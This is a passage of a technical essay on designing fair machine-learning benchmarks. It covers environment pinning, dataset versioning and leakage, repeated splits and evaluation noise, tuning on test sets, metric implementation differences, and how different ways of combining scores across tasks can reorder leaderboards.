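AlgoPerf's engineers aimed for functional equivalence, in which two implementations do the same mathematics and differ only in rounding. Individual runs may diverge, but average scores should agree. Limozin and colleagues tested their repairs this way. The corrected code averaged 54.0, and an independent implementation in another framework averaged 53.8.

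A comparison of methods should above all reach a conclusion that still holds when the environment changes. Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019), in *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, call this inferential reproducibility and warn that fixing the seed can work against it. They trained several image classifiers with ten seeds each on six datasets. The ranking of eight network designs changed greatly between seeds on handwritten digits but was more stable on a harder set of photographs.

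Fixing one seed would have made any of those rankings perfectly repeatable, but the benchmark results would not have shown the variance that users still get when they train with other seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), training one configuration with three seeds overturned five conclusions that the researchers had already written down. A benchmark can keep each run repeatable and still show the variance by publishing a list of seeds and training every method with all of them.

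### What to pin and what to publish

Others can rebuild an environment if the benchmark publishes:

- A container, which packages the code with its libraries and most of the operating system. Copies inside the container are safer than a script that downloads them, because environments drift when outside dependencies change, as Buchanan, Linderman and Re note in *Benchmarks as Software*.
- A lock file, which lists the exact version of every library, including those that other libraries bring in.
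- Hashes of the data, code and trained models. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes.
- A description of the hardware: the type and number of accelerators, the processor, the memory and the driver version. A container holds neither the GPU nor its driver, and with ordinary data loaders the number of GPUs can change the order of the training data.
- The values of settings that would otherwise come from defaults, such as the length of an episode, and the limits on time and memory.

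It also helps to state how closely others can expect to reproduce a benchmark's data and results. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a benchmark of scientific data analysis, publishes its library versions and GPU specifications. It states that its files and questions can be reproduced exactly, but model scores only partially.

How much of the setup to fix depends on what the benchmark measures. If it measures time, everything down to the chip has to stay the same. If it measures accuracy or reward, using different machines may be acceptable, which is why Hundal and colleagues spread their runs over three servers with different GPUs. The accelerator could still affect these scores slightly, so it makes sense to divide every method's runs among the machines in the same way.

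Freezing the environment also has a drawback, because practitioners move to newer tools. Kasimbeg and colleagues describe a tension between controlling the measurements and staying relevant to current practice. If AlgoPerf had stayed with the older PyTorch, submissions in that framework would have had a large handicap on click prediction that PyTorch 2.0 users no longer face. A frozen environment also preserves bugs. The DeepSpeed error dated from September 2024, and a container built the following month would have reproduced the weak baselines for years.

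The best compromise is probably to freeze the environment for one round of comparisons, upgrade it between rounds, and rerun the baselines after each upgrade. This takes more work than copying old scores, but it means that methods from different rounds are compared under the same conditions. Running a few of the methods in a second framework would add a check that no container can provide, since agreement with an independent implementation showed that the DeepSpeed repair was right.

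## Datasets, splits and what each split may be used for

A benchmark's data can change between runs, just as its software can. The Therapeutics Data Commons (TDC), a public collection of drug-discovery datasets, runs 22 leaderboards for methods that predict ADMET properties, meaning how the body takes up, processes and excretes a drug and whether the drug is toxic. In *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026) re-ran two of the leading methods on all 22. Most scores came within 0.01 of the published ones, but on oral bioavailability (how much of a swallowed drug reaches the bloodstream) both methods did far worse than their leaderboard entries. The data may have changed in the meantime, but nobody can check because TDC publishes no version numbers, hashes or change log.

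### What a dataset has to specify

A benchmark should give each dataset a version number and a hash, and record both with every published score. It must also state the preprocessing, the split, the licence and the population the data represents.

Preprocessing includes the rule for recognising duplicates. Duplicate molecules can be hard to recognise because chemists write molecules as text strings, and one molecule can have several strings. TDC's test molecules were removed from the pretraining data of MiniMol, a network that led seven TDC leaderboards, by comparing strings. When Koleiev and colleagues repeated this filtering, the drug danazol stayed in the pretraining data because one record described its three-dimensional form and the other did not. Official splits can also contain duplicates. *ToxLens* (2026) found six structures that occur in both the development and the test part of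 TDC's dataset on hERG, a heart channel that some drugs block.

Test information that reaches training or tuning in this way is called leakage, and it is common. *MassSpecGym in the Wild* reviewed the 26 papers that reported results on the molecule-identification benchmark MassSpecGym in its first year. At least 17 had evaluation problems, including leakage. *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025) concluded that such faults undermine nearly all published results on another chemistry benchmark. Chemistry World's *Benchmark flaws may be distorting AI drug-discovery leaderboards* reported on an audit of 51 drug-discovery datasets. The audit found flaws that can change which algorithms appear to work best.

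A benchmark should define its split by listing the examples in each part, because a ratio such as 80 to 20 doesn't specify which examples go where. The kind of split also matters. *Do Larger Models Really Win in Drug Discovery?* (2026) compared families of methods on 52 task-metric combinations under three kinds of split. A random split ignores chemical structure. A scaffold split puts all molecules with the same core into the same part, and a structure-separated split keeps training and test molecules further apart. The table counts each family's wins.

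| Split | Classical machine learning | Graph networks | Sequence models | Large language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38 | 2 | 11 | 1 |
| Scaffold | 25 | 13 | 13 | 1 |
| Structure-separated | 11 | 19 | 21 | 1 |

Classical methods won most often under random splits and lost that lead when the test molecules were unlike the training molecules. Under a random split, many test molecules have close relatives in the training data, which probably helps methods that rely on similarity between molecules. The right split depends on the cases people will use the method for. A laboratory that fills gaps in a known series of compounds can learn something from a random split, while one that searches for new kinds of drugs needs a split that puts different structures in the training and test sets.

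A dataset's licence is easy to overlook. *A Systematic Evaluation of Co-folding Model Representations for Small-Molecule Learning* (2026) lists the task, metric and size of 18 TDC datasets, which range from 578 to 13,130 molecules, and notes that TDC's code has an MIT licence, but a code licence does not necessarily cover the data. Without permission to keep and share copies of the data, nobody can preserve an old version for later comparisons.

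### Which datasets to include

Even perfectly specified datasets can favor one method over another. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) argued that a method has to suit the tasks its field happens to have settled on to be seen as superior. They averaged the scores of about 55 models over smaller sets of the eight language tasks in SuperGLUE. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different orderings of the top three.

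They also pointed to GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, in which seven of the eight tasks require judging how two or more texts relate to each other. This suits Transformers, whose attention mechanism can compare the words of one text directly with those of another. A benchmark made up of different but equally plausible tasks might have encouraged other designs.

The models in that analysis are long out of date, but recent work on other methods has found the same effect. In *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues (2026) compared seven algorithms that look for unusual records, such as fraudulent payments. For each comparison, they usually drew 100 datasets at random from a pool of 690, and they also varied the metric, hyper-parameters and seeds. Five of the seven algorithms each came first in more than 10% of the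 settings. The choice of datasets and hyper-parameters changed the ranking most, while seeds hardly changed it.

Of the other two algorithms, one came first in only 1 of 1,016 settings and the other in none, so a favorable choice of datasets can determine which good method wins but can't easily make a poor one win. Klüttermann and colleagues recommend at least 200 datasets. With that many, an algorithm's rank still varied with a standard deviation of about 0.2, while the best and worst average ranks differed by only 1.5. They used fast classical algorithms and drew the hyper-parameters at random, so a benchmark that tunes every method might get a steadier ranking from fewer datasets.

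Few fields have 200 suitable datasets, and training on all of them would often take too much compute. In *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, Gusev and Zaytsev (2026) tested ways to choose a few representative datasets. They described each dataset with numbers, such as its size and statistical features. One strategy starts with the dataset farthest from the average description and keeps adding the one farthest from those already chosen. On 112 time-series datasets, the best strategy chose five that ranked methods in nearly the same order as the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 means the same order. On 30 recommender datasets, the strategies were hardly better than random choice. The approach presumably works only where the descriptions capture what makes methods succeed or fail.

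A rule of this kind also keeps the full results from influencing which datasets are chosen. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) found that choosing datasets selectively can distort a method's apparent performance even as the number of reported datasets grows. Reporting results by type of dataset also helps. In *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), which compares methods for predicting the time until an event such as death, the methods' average ranks shifted markedly between datasets with fewer than 5,000 examples and larger ones, which a single average over both groups would have hidden.

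### One fixed test set or many splits

Most benchmarks have one official split, so every method is tested on the same examples, scores from different years stay comparable, and the organisers can keep the test labels secret. But the official test set is only one sample from the population. For a model with 75% accuracy, this sampling gives a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points with 50,000 test examples and about 3 points with 200. Many benchmarks have test sets closer to the smaller size. Eve and colleagues found that, among the most used fifth of the datasets on OpenML, a public repository, more than half had fewer than 1,000 examples in total.

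The alternative is to divide the data again at random, train and test afresh, and average the scores over *K* such splits. This is a form of cross-validation. Nadeau and Bengio, who defined the expected error of an algorithm, also worked out the variance of this average:

$$\operatorname{Var}[\bar{s}_K]=\frac{1}{K}\,\sigma^2+\frac{K-1}{K}\,\tau$$

Here σ² is the variance of the score from a single split, and τ is the covariance between the scores from two splits of the same dataset. As *K* grows, the first term shrinks toward zero and the second approaches τ. This covariance remains because all the splits draw on the same finite collection of examples. If that collection contains too many easy cases, they raise the scores across splits. Reshuffling will not reveal this problem, and only new data can reduce τ.

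Nadeau and Bengio suggested that τ is roughly σ² times the share of the data used for testing. If that share is 20% and a single split has a standard deviation of 2 points, the average has a standard deviation of 1.2 points after five splits, 0.98 after 20 and 0.89 after infinitely many. On this estimate there is little reason to use more than five splits, and many researchers already stop there.

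### What more splits gain

Eve and colleagues tested that advice by measuring the "sample gain", which is how many times larger the test set would have to be for a single split to have as little evaluation noise as the average over *K* splits. Evaluation noise is the difference between a trained model's score on the test set and the score it would get on unlimited data.

To measure it, they needed far more data than an ordinary benchmark has. They repeatedly drew a small dataset and split it into training and test parts. They also scored each trained model on a very large separate set (100,000 examples in the simulations) to get a nearly exact score, and subtracted this from the test score to find the evaluation noise. They then scored models from single splits on larger and larger test sets until the noise was as low as that of the *K*-split average.

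In the simulations, each model trained on 1,000 examples, and the test set held 20% of the data. After 200 splits, the gain was 4.8 for ridge regression (a simple linear method) and 4.9 for a method that averages many decision trees. The gain was 10 for a small neural network and 15 for a regression on randomly drawn features, where the curve flattened only after about 100 splits.

An approximate formula in the same paper explains why the methods differ so much:

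$$G_K\approx\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\,\omega},\qquad \omega=t\,\rho$$

*G_K* is the gain, *t* is the test share of the data, and ρ is the correlation between the errors that models from two different splits make on the same held-out examples. Eve and colleagues call ω the redundancy. A stable method such as ridge regression learns nearly the same model from every split, so ρ is close to 1. With *t* = 0.2 and 200 splits, the formula then gives a gain of 4.9. Together, the splits test the method on the whole dataset, which is five times as large as one test part, so more splits would add little. An unstable method produces models that make different mistakes on the same example, and these partly cancel in the average. A gain of 15 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.3.

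The real-data experiments tested four image networks on scans of lymph-node tissue and three pretrained language models on restaurant and shop reviews. In the best case, the gain reached about 11 after 20 splits. The gain was still rising after the fifth split in every setting, contrary to the usual advice. Giving each part of a split the same mix of classes made almost no difference for the three image networks that learned the task properly.

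Researchers can also use the redundancy to decide when to stop adding splits. After three splits, the researcher estimates it by taking the examples that two splits both held out, correlating the two models' losses on them, averaging over the pairs of splits and multiplying by *t*. With a redundancy of 0.18, the predicted gain is 4.5 after 20 splits and only 5.4 after 200, so running 200 would be wasteful. With a redundancy of 0.05, the predicted gains are about 10 and 18, and further splits may be worth the extra computation.

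The estimate from three splits is rough. On 243 simulated configurations that Eve and colleagues had set aside for this check, its correlation with the logarithm of the gain after 200 splits was −0.65. Using five splits strengthened the correlation to −0.73. Still, no run in the most redundant third reached a gain of 8 after 20 splits, so the rule is fairly safe as a signal to stop. The rule only works with metrics that are averages over individual examples, which excludes some common metrics such as the area under the ROC curve.

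The gain applies only to evaluation noise. A comparison of methods must also estimate how much the trained models vary in quality from one training set or seed to the next. Retraining with new seeds on one fixed split cannot replace new splits. It averages out the errors specific to each trained model, but the result still depends on which examples landed in the test set. If a method has no randomness, retraining it on the same split produces the same model.

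Using more splits can make a correct ranking much more likely without guaranteeing it. In the experiments with reviews, a few failed runs pulled the average of XLM-RoBERTa, one of the language models, slightly below BERT's. With the two averages this close, 20 splits ranked them correctly 56% of the time, which is little better than chance, compared with 24% for a single split.

### Where a fixed split is the better choice

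Twenty splits need twenty times as much training as one, and tuning on each split multiplies that again. With 30 configurations per split, each method needs 600 training runs on every dataset. Tuning once and reusing the configuration in the other splits would take less training, but examples that helped to choose the configuration would then appear in the test parts of those splits. The amount of training rules out repeated splitting for most large networks. These networks often come with large test sets, where the random choice of examples is a minor problem anyway and other faults, such as wrong labels, matter more. Dehghani and colleagues cite a finding that about 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong, and that correcting such errors can change the order of models with similar scores.

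Sometimes new splits are impossible or would change what the benchmark tests. Outsiders can't reshuffle a test set whose labels are secret. In forecasting, the training data has to come before the test data. If a benchmark separates molecules by structure, a random split would undo that separation. Organisers can still draw several splits that respect these constraints on time or structure, for example by moving the cut-off date or by assigning whole groups of related molecules at random.

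### Why the test set should not choose the configuration

Whether the split is fixed or repeated, the test part should be used only for the final score, so even scaling constants and the choice of input features have to come from the other parts. Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2022) followed this rule in *Image Classification with Small Datasets*, using five datasets with published splits. Tuning on validation data raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy by about 13 points over its default settings, and only one of ten specialised methods then clearly beat it.

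If researchers also use the test split to choose a configuration, the winner's score comes out too high. Suppose 30 configurations all have a true accuracy of 80%, and each is scored on 1,000 test examples. Their scores would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If the configurations' errors were independent, the best of the 30 would score about 82.6% on average. In practice, models from the same method tend to fail on the same examples, which makes the inflation smaller.

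Many researchers choose their settings on the labeled validation set and report the score on that same set, partly because the official test labels of ImageNet and GLUE are not public. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the consequences in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, using 36,000 trained models. They tested eight networks on each of five tasks: the image task CIFAR-10, the small artificial signal task MNIST-1D, and three small language tasks from GLUE.

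The experiment consisted of 30 paired runs for each network. Each run drew a new split and 30 random configurations, and trained one model with each configuration. It then selected one model by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy, and compared their test accuracies. Because both rules chose from the same 30 models, any difference came from the selection rule.

| Who tunes on the test set | Networks that overtake a rival, out of 40 |
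|---|---|
| One network, while its rivals tune on validation data | 18 |
| All networks | 2 |

When every network was tuned on the test set, all the scores rose by similar amounts and the winner stayed the same on all five tasks. The two changes of rank involved networks that were only 0.30 and 0.14 points apart, far less than their variation between runs. In 35 of the 40 cases, the average increase was smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

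That last comparison understates the harm from inflation, because averaging over 30 runs cuts the noise by a factor of more than five but leaves the inflation unchanged. On one language task, RoBERTa led DeBERTa by 0.5 points when both were tuned on validation data. Tuning DeBERTa on the test set added 1.6 points to its score, enough to put it ahead of RoBERTa tuned on validation data. Mixing the two kinds of score in one table is therefore unfair. If every method in a table was tuned on the test set, the ranking may still be correct, though the accuracies are too high.

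The experiment covers a mild form of the problem, because random search doesn't use earlier test scores to choose the next trial, and 30 trials are few. Fregonara and colleagues note that a search that learns from earlier results could inflate scores more. They tested only classification, on fairly small tasks, and the networks' scores on CIFAR-10 were too far apart for tuning to change much. Every network also had the same number of trials, whereas a method given more trials would have more chances to find a configuration that happens to suit the test set.

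### Reusing a test set for years

A research field can tune on a test set without any single group doing so, because each new paper builds on whatever scored well before. Blum and Hardt described an attack that raises test scores without any learning. On a task with two classes, someone submits many lists of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each example. The vote's advantage over chance on the test set grows roughly as √(*i*/*N*), where *i* is the number of submissions and *N* the number of test examples. With 10,000 test examples, the vote would score about 52% after 100 submissions and about 71% after 10,000, but its expected accuracy on new data would remain 50%.

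Actual benchmarks have held up much better. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which had been heavily used for years, by repeating the original collection process. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14% on ImageNet, but the models kept their order, and Fregonara and colleagues attribute most of the drop to differences between the old and new images. Roelofs and colleagues found no significant overfitting from test-set reuse in classification contests on Kaggle, a competition website. Researchers don't behave like Blum and Hardt's attacker, and having many classes also makes a test set harder to overfit. Arora and Zhang object that nobody can collect a new test set for rare or one-off events, so some datasets can't be checked this way.

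Tuning on public test data can raise a model's rank, as Koleiev and colleagues showed on the 22 ADMET leaderboards. They built two versions of their prediction models, one of which deliberately used the test data to select input features and hyper-parameters. That version reached the top three on 10 leaderboards, compared with 2 for the version that did not. On the leaderboard for predicting how fast liver extracts break down a drug, using the test data this way moved the model from 14th place to first.

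Accidental leakage of test data can also inflate a method's ranking. The code for two leaderboard entries by one developer called a function that reshuffled all the data before tuning, which put test molecules into the validation set. After Koleiev and colleagues corrected the error, one entry fell from first place to third and the other from second to eighth.

These results are compatible with those of Fregonara and colleagues. Only one side tuned on the test set, which is the unfair case in both studies. The search was also more aggressive, since it added groups of features step by step and then used earlier results to choose new hyper-parameters. The test sets are tiny, with fewer than 200 molecules in nine of the 22 datasets. Koleiev and colleagues counted the best rank among three stages of tuning, both for models tuned on the test set and for those that weren't, so both totals are somewhat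 inflated. Several of them work for Receptor.AI, a company that develops models of this kind, but their code and a copy of the data are public.

One proposal is to keep test sets hidden and have developers submit models instead of scores. This would prevent direct tuning on the test data, but outsiders couldn't split the data again, and a small hidden test set is as noisy as a small public one. A benchmark with little data could use repeated splits of a public part to compare methods and keep a hidden part for an occasional check. For a large dataset, one fixed test set with hidden labels is probably enough, provided the organisers limit how often each group can see its score.

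## Metrics and how scores are combined across tasks

After choosing the test examples, benchmark designers must still decide how to score a model's output and how to combine scores from several tasks into a ranking. Either decision can change which model ranks first, even if no one retrains a model.

### What it takes to fix a metric

Papers can use the same metric name for different formulas. In medical imaging, researchers often score a program's outline of a tumor by its Hausdorff distance from an expert's outline. This is the largest distance from any point on either outline to the nearest point on the other. One stray point can determine this value, so many papers report the 95th percentile of the distances instead.

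Podobnik and Vrtovec (2024), in *Understanding implementation pitfalls of distance-based metrics for image segmentation*, compared 11 open-source tools and found several formulas for the percentile version of the Hausdorff distance. MONAI takes the 95th percentile of the distances in each direction and reports the larger one, while Plastimatch reports their average. If the two percentiles are 4 mm and 20 mm, MONAI returns 20 mm and Plastimatch 12 mm. On 80 pairs of tumor outlines from mammograms, Plastimatch's values averaged about 36 mm below those of Google DeepMind's tool, and on single pairs some tools differed from DeepMind's by more than 100 mm. If a program misses the tumor completely, its outline is empty. Most tools then return an error, infinity or no number, but seg-metrics returns a Hausdorff distance of 0, which is a perfect score. A researcher could report a significant improvement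 on unchanged outlines by switching tools, and *MeshMetrics* (2025) notes that researchers often don't report which tool they used.

A metric's settings can also change the score. *MassSpecGym in the Wild* tested one method's guesses at the identity of molecules. The method got 9.05% right when a guess had to match only the two-dimensional structure, and 4.97% when it also had to match the spatial arrangement, which often can't be determined from the input data. *Machine Learning Evaluation Metric Discrepancies across Programming Languages and Their Components* (2024) found that even precision, an everyday metric, differs between libraries. Two common libraries return one value for all classes together, while others return a value for each class. It is safest for the benchmark to collect raw outputs and score them all with one published version of the code.

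The protocol must also specify when to measure. A run produces many checkpoints (saved versions of the model), and its score can come from the last one, the best one, or an average over the last few. Picking the checkpoint with the best test score inflates the result, just as picking a configuration that way does, so the choice should be based on validation scores.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found a ranking that depended on whether a method's score was a maximum or, as is more usual, its performance at the end of training. On 26 Atari games, the published scores put a method called CURL ahead of an older one, DER, but CURL's score was a maximum. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's protocol, it did far better than CURL's published result, and their own runs strongly favored DER.

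A benchmark also needs a rule for scoring failed runs. Suppose a method scores 80 when it works but crashes in one run out of five. Its average is 80 if the benchmark drops the crashes and 64 if it counts them as zero. *TML-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on data-science tasks, takes the median of the earliest five successful runs, so an agent that often crashes can score as well as a reliable one. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (Hu, Liu and Fu, 2026) compares methods that rank possible causes of failures in large software systems. It gives every invalid output a zero and keeps it in the average.

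Some failures are hard to notice. Hu and colleagues ran one method that called a function missing from a newer version of a library. The code caught the error and returned the suspects in the order of the input columns, which looked like an ordinary answer. This happened in all 30 test cases with the new library and in none with the old one. Comparing each output with the input order is an easy way to check for this kind of fault.

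### Final quality or time to a target

A benchmark can give every method the same training budget and compare final quality, or set a target quality and compare the time needed to reach it. These approaches can rank methods differently because training curves cross. Dahl and colleagues show two runs of the same optimiser on ImageNet that ended with errors of 24.0% and 24.4%. The run with the lower error changed several times during training, even when they compared only the best error each run had reached so far.

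Comparing final quality at a fixed budget favors the method that is best when the budget runs out, however late it improves. This suits users who will train for about that long anyway. Time to a target favors the method that reaches the target first and ignores any later improvement. It is a suitable metric for a benchmark of training speed, but the result depends on the target. A lax target favors methods that improve quickly at first, and a very strict one may leave most methods without a finishing time.

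For each AlgoPerf task, Dahl and colleagues set the target by tuning four popular optimisers with 200 trials each, retraining the best configuration with 20 seeds, and taking the median of the best validation errors. Using the median keeps one lucky run from setting a target that nobody can reach reliably. A submission that misses the target within the time limit gets an infinite time. Dahl and colleagues measure wall-clock time because training-step counts would mean little when each submission can define a step.

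### One pair of methods, two winners

Suppose methods A and B have these scores on three tasks:

| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean | Tasks won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 60 | 70.0 | 1 |
| B | 70 | 62 | 62 | 64.7 | 2 |

A has the higher mean, but B wins two of the three tasks. The mean shows which method earns more points overall, if the tasks matter equally and a point is worth the same on each. The count of wins shows which method is more likely to do better on a task picked at random. A company that will run one method on all three tasks may prefer A. A user with a single task that could be any of the three has better odds with B, but risks a large loss for a small gain.

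### Rules that use the size of the scores

Raw scores from different tasks often have different units, so most benchmarks first normalise them:

$$x=\frac{s-s_{\text{low}}}{s_{\text{high}}-s_{\text{low}}}$$

Here *s* is the raw score, and the two reference scores become 0 and 1. For Atari games, researchers usually use a random player's score as the low reference and an average human's score as the high one. The **mean of normalised scores** then averages *x* over runs and tasks, but one task can dominate it. In results on 55 Atari games, Agarwal and colleagues found two methods with normalised scores above 50 on James Bond. That game alone adds more than 0.9 to the mean, almost as much as playing every game at human level. The median has the opposite fault, because it stays the same even if scores on nearly half of the tasks are zero.

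Agarwal and colleagues recommended the **interquartile mean** as a compromise. It pools the scores from all runs and tasks, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. It needs fewer runs than the median to detect the same improvement. But a method can fail completely in up to a quarter of its runs without the severity of those failures affecting its score, so the interquartile mean is a poor choice where failures have serious consequences.

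They also proposed the **optimality gap**, the average shortfall from a target score γ:

$$\text{gap}=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max(\gamma-x_{m,n},\,0)$$

*M* is the number of tasks, *N* is the number of runs on each, and *x* with its subscripts is the normalised score of one run. A lower gap is better. Scores above γ count as γ, so a very high score on one game can't make up for weak results on others. The weakness is that somebody must choose γ, and the choice can change which method wins. In the example with A and B, B wins with a target of 62 raw points, where A has a gap of 1.3 and B has a gap of 0, but A wins with a target of 100.

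Some benchmarks divide each method's error on each task by a baseline's error and take the geometric mean of the ratios across tasks, as *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) does. The choice of baseline then can't change the ranking of the methods. However, tasks that are nearly solved can count for too much, because going from 99.8% to 99.9% accuracy halves the error.

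### Rules that use only the order

**Mean rank** can combine scores measured in different units. On each task, the best method gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and tied methods share the average of their ranks. Each method's ranks are then averaged over the tasks. Ranks ignore the size of the differences between scores, so a win by 0.1 points counts as much as a win by 20.

An **Elo rating**, which comes from chess, treats each task as a match between every pair of methods. A win counts as one point and a tie as half a point. The ratings *R* are the numbers that best fit the results under this formula, given in *GenArena* (2026) among others:

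$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) explain that a lead of 400 Elo points on their leaderboard of methods for tabular data corresponds to winning about 91% of the time. B wins two tasks out of three, so its rating is about 120 points above A's. If every method runs on every task, Elo and mean rank always produce the same order, because both depend only on each method's total of wins and ties. A table that reports both therefore provides less independent evidence than it seems to. *TaskBridge* (2026), for instance, ranks 31 methods by averaging their positions on eight measures, including two mean ranks and two Elo ratings.

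Mean rank and Elo also depend on which other methods are compared. Suppose we add methods C and D to the comparison of A and B. C scores 80 and D scores 75 on the first task, and both score 50 on each of the others, so A beats both on every task. The table shows which of A and B leads before and after C and D are added. The second row uses scores normalised within each task so that the best method gets 1 and the worst gets 0, as in TML-Bench.

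| Rule | Only A and B | After C and D enter |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of raw scores | A, 70.0 to 64.7 | A, 70.0 to 64.7 |
| Mean, normalised by best and worst entrant | B, 0.67 to 0.33 | A, 0.89 to 0.67 |
| Mean rank (lower is better) | B, 1.33 to 1.67 | A, 1.67 to 2.00 |
| Elo | B, by about 120 | A, by about 76 |

Three of the four rules now rank A above B, although neither method's scores have changed. The new order has some justification, because C and D show that B lost heavily on the first task. But anyone could produce the same effect deliberately by choosing which weak methods to enter.

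In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked older language models on 57 school and university subjects by averaging their ranks for accuracy, speed and answer length. On world history, adding a sixteenth model, which was less accurate than all the others and came last overall, moved Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. Such reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects. If a majority vote among the metrics decides each pair of models, other entrants don't affect the result, but the results can form a cycle. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4.

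Arrow's theorem of 1950 shows that, with three or more methods, no rule based only on rankings can always produce a consistent order, respect unanimous preferences, avoid letting one task or metric decide everything, and rank any two methods without regard to the others. The theorem doesn't apply to the mean of raw scores, which uses the size of the differences, but then a point has to mean the same on every task. Designers who prefer ranks or Elo can at least fix the set of reference methods in advance.

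One clear advantage of ranks is that they are harder to manipulate. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks' test data a developer would have to train on to put a given model first. On a leaderboard with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the typical model needed 13 tasks under the mean score and 22 under the mean win rate. The mean win rate is the average share of rivals that a model beats, and it orders models the same way as mean rank when there are no ties.

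### Performance profiles

A **performance profile** shows a whole curve for each method instead of a single number. For training times, the curve is

$$\rho_A(\tau)=\frac{\text{number of tasks on which A takes at most }\tau\text{ times the fastest time}}{\text{number of tasks}}$$

If method A has a ρ of 0.25 at τ = 1 and 0.75 at τ = 2, it was the fastest on a quarter of the tasks and took at most twice the fastest time on three quarters. A failed run is given an infinite time, so it never counts toward ρ. The curves of two methods often cross, so a leaderboard must reduce each curve to one number. AlgoPerf does this by averaging the curve's height between τ = 1 and τ = 4. Because the fastest time depends on which methods are entered, profile scores from different years are not comparable. Dahl and colleagues suggest tracking progress with the geometric mean of the raw times instead.

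Agarwal and colleagues use a version of the performance profile for scores, in which the curve shows the share of runs that score above each value of τ. If the reference scores are fixed, a method's curve doesn't depend on which other methods are in the comparison. On Atari, the curve for the method IQN was above that for Rainbow at scores more than twice the human level and below it at lower scores, a difference that no single average could show.

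### How much the rule changes real leaderboards

In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues found that the ranking of Atari methods changed depending on whether scores were combined across games using the median, the interquartile mean or the optimality gap. Newer methods had improved on average but seemed to do worse on the games where they were still below human level.

Recent results on finished language models show that changing how scores are combined can replace all the top models or barely affect the ranking. *Position: Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* (2026) ranked 54 models by their mean over ten tasks and again by their weakest task, and the two rankings had no top-five model in common. *FinTrace* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial work, replaced the mean of its nine metrics with the median and also left out each metric in turn. The top three never changed, and the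 rank correlation with the published order stayed at or above 0.974. The results may differ partly because a mean is much more like a median than a minimum.

Oh (2026), in *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, examined the top models on ten leaderboards in several fields. For each pair, Oh checked whether the model with the better mean also won more than 60% of the tasks, whether its average lead was more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the lead across tasks, and whether it would still lead if a fifth of the tasks were removed. More than half of the pairs failed at least one check. A model can be better on average without passing all three, so this doesn't mean that half of the rankings are wrong. Using more tasks did not help much on the one benchmark where Oh tested this.

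Hu and colleagues used the same ratio of average lead to spread, with a stricter threshold of 1. Of the 15 leads above that threshold, 14 held on every software system in the benchmark, while 6 of the 8 below it reversed on at least one system. This is partly arithmetic, because with only three or four systems per benchmark, a single clear reversal widens the spread and lowers the ratio. The ratio is still a useful warning to print beside a mean. In the three-task example, A's average lead over B is 5.3 points and the spread is 12.7, so the ratio is 0.42, which passes Oh's threshold but not Hu's.

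If a benchmark publishes the score of every run on every task, which takes almost no effort, readers can try other rules for combining scores. Hu and colleagues looked for such data in 23 papers from their field and could access the released material for 21. None of those 21 papers had published enough to recompute all of its main comparisons.

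## A shared hyper-parameter search

Every score in a benchmark belongs to a configuration that won some search, and another search might have picked a different winner. To give all methods the same search, a tuning rule has to fix four things:

- Search space: the hyper-parameters that the search may change, and the values or ranges it may try.
- Search algorithm: how it picks the configurations.
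- Budget: how many configurations, or how much compute, each method gets.
- Selection criterion: the data, metric and checkpoint that decide which configuration wins.

Han (2026), in *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers*, compared an ordinary Transformer with a design that runs the same few layers repeatedly. With identical settings, the new design's loss was 0.20 nats higher (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). After a grid search over eight configurations of each, its loss was 0.23 nats lower, though the search used a single seed. The new design also takes two to three times as long per training step, so a search with equal compute instead of equal trials could have covered 16 to 24 Transformer configurations.

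### Grid search and the price of two more hyper-parameters

Suppose method A has three hyper-parameters: the learning rate, the weight decay and the dropout rate (the share of a network's units that training switches off at random). A grid search then has four steps:

1. The researcher lists a few values for each hyper-parameter, say 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 for the learning rate, 0, 0.01 and 0.1 for weight decay, and 0 and 0.2 for dropout.
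2. The program forms every combination, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 configurations.
3. It trains a model with each configuration and scores it on the validation data.
4. It keeps the configuration with the best validation score, and only this one goes on to the test data.

Grid search is easy to describe and repeat, and all the runs can go at the same time. The trouble is that the number of runs is a product. Method B has the same three hyper-parameters plus two of its own, and three values for each of those bring its grid to 24 × 3 × 3 = 216 configurations. What B actually gets depends on what the benchmark keeps equal:

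| What is equal | Runs for A | Runs for B |
|---|---|---|
| Density of the grid | 24 | 216 |
| Number of trials | 24 | 24 |
| Compute, if B takes three times as long per run | 24 | 8 |
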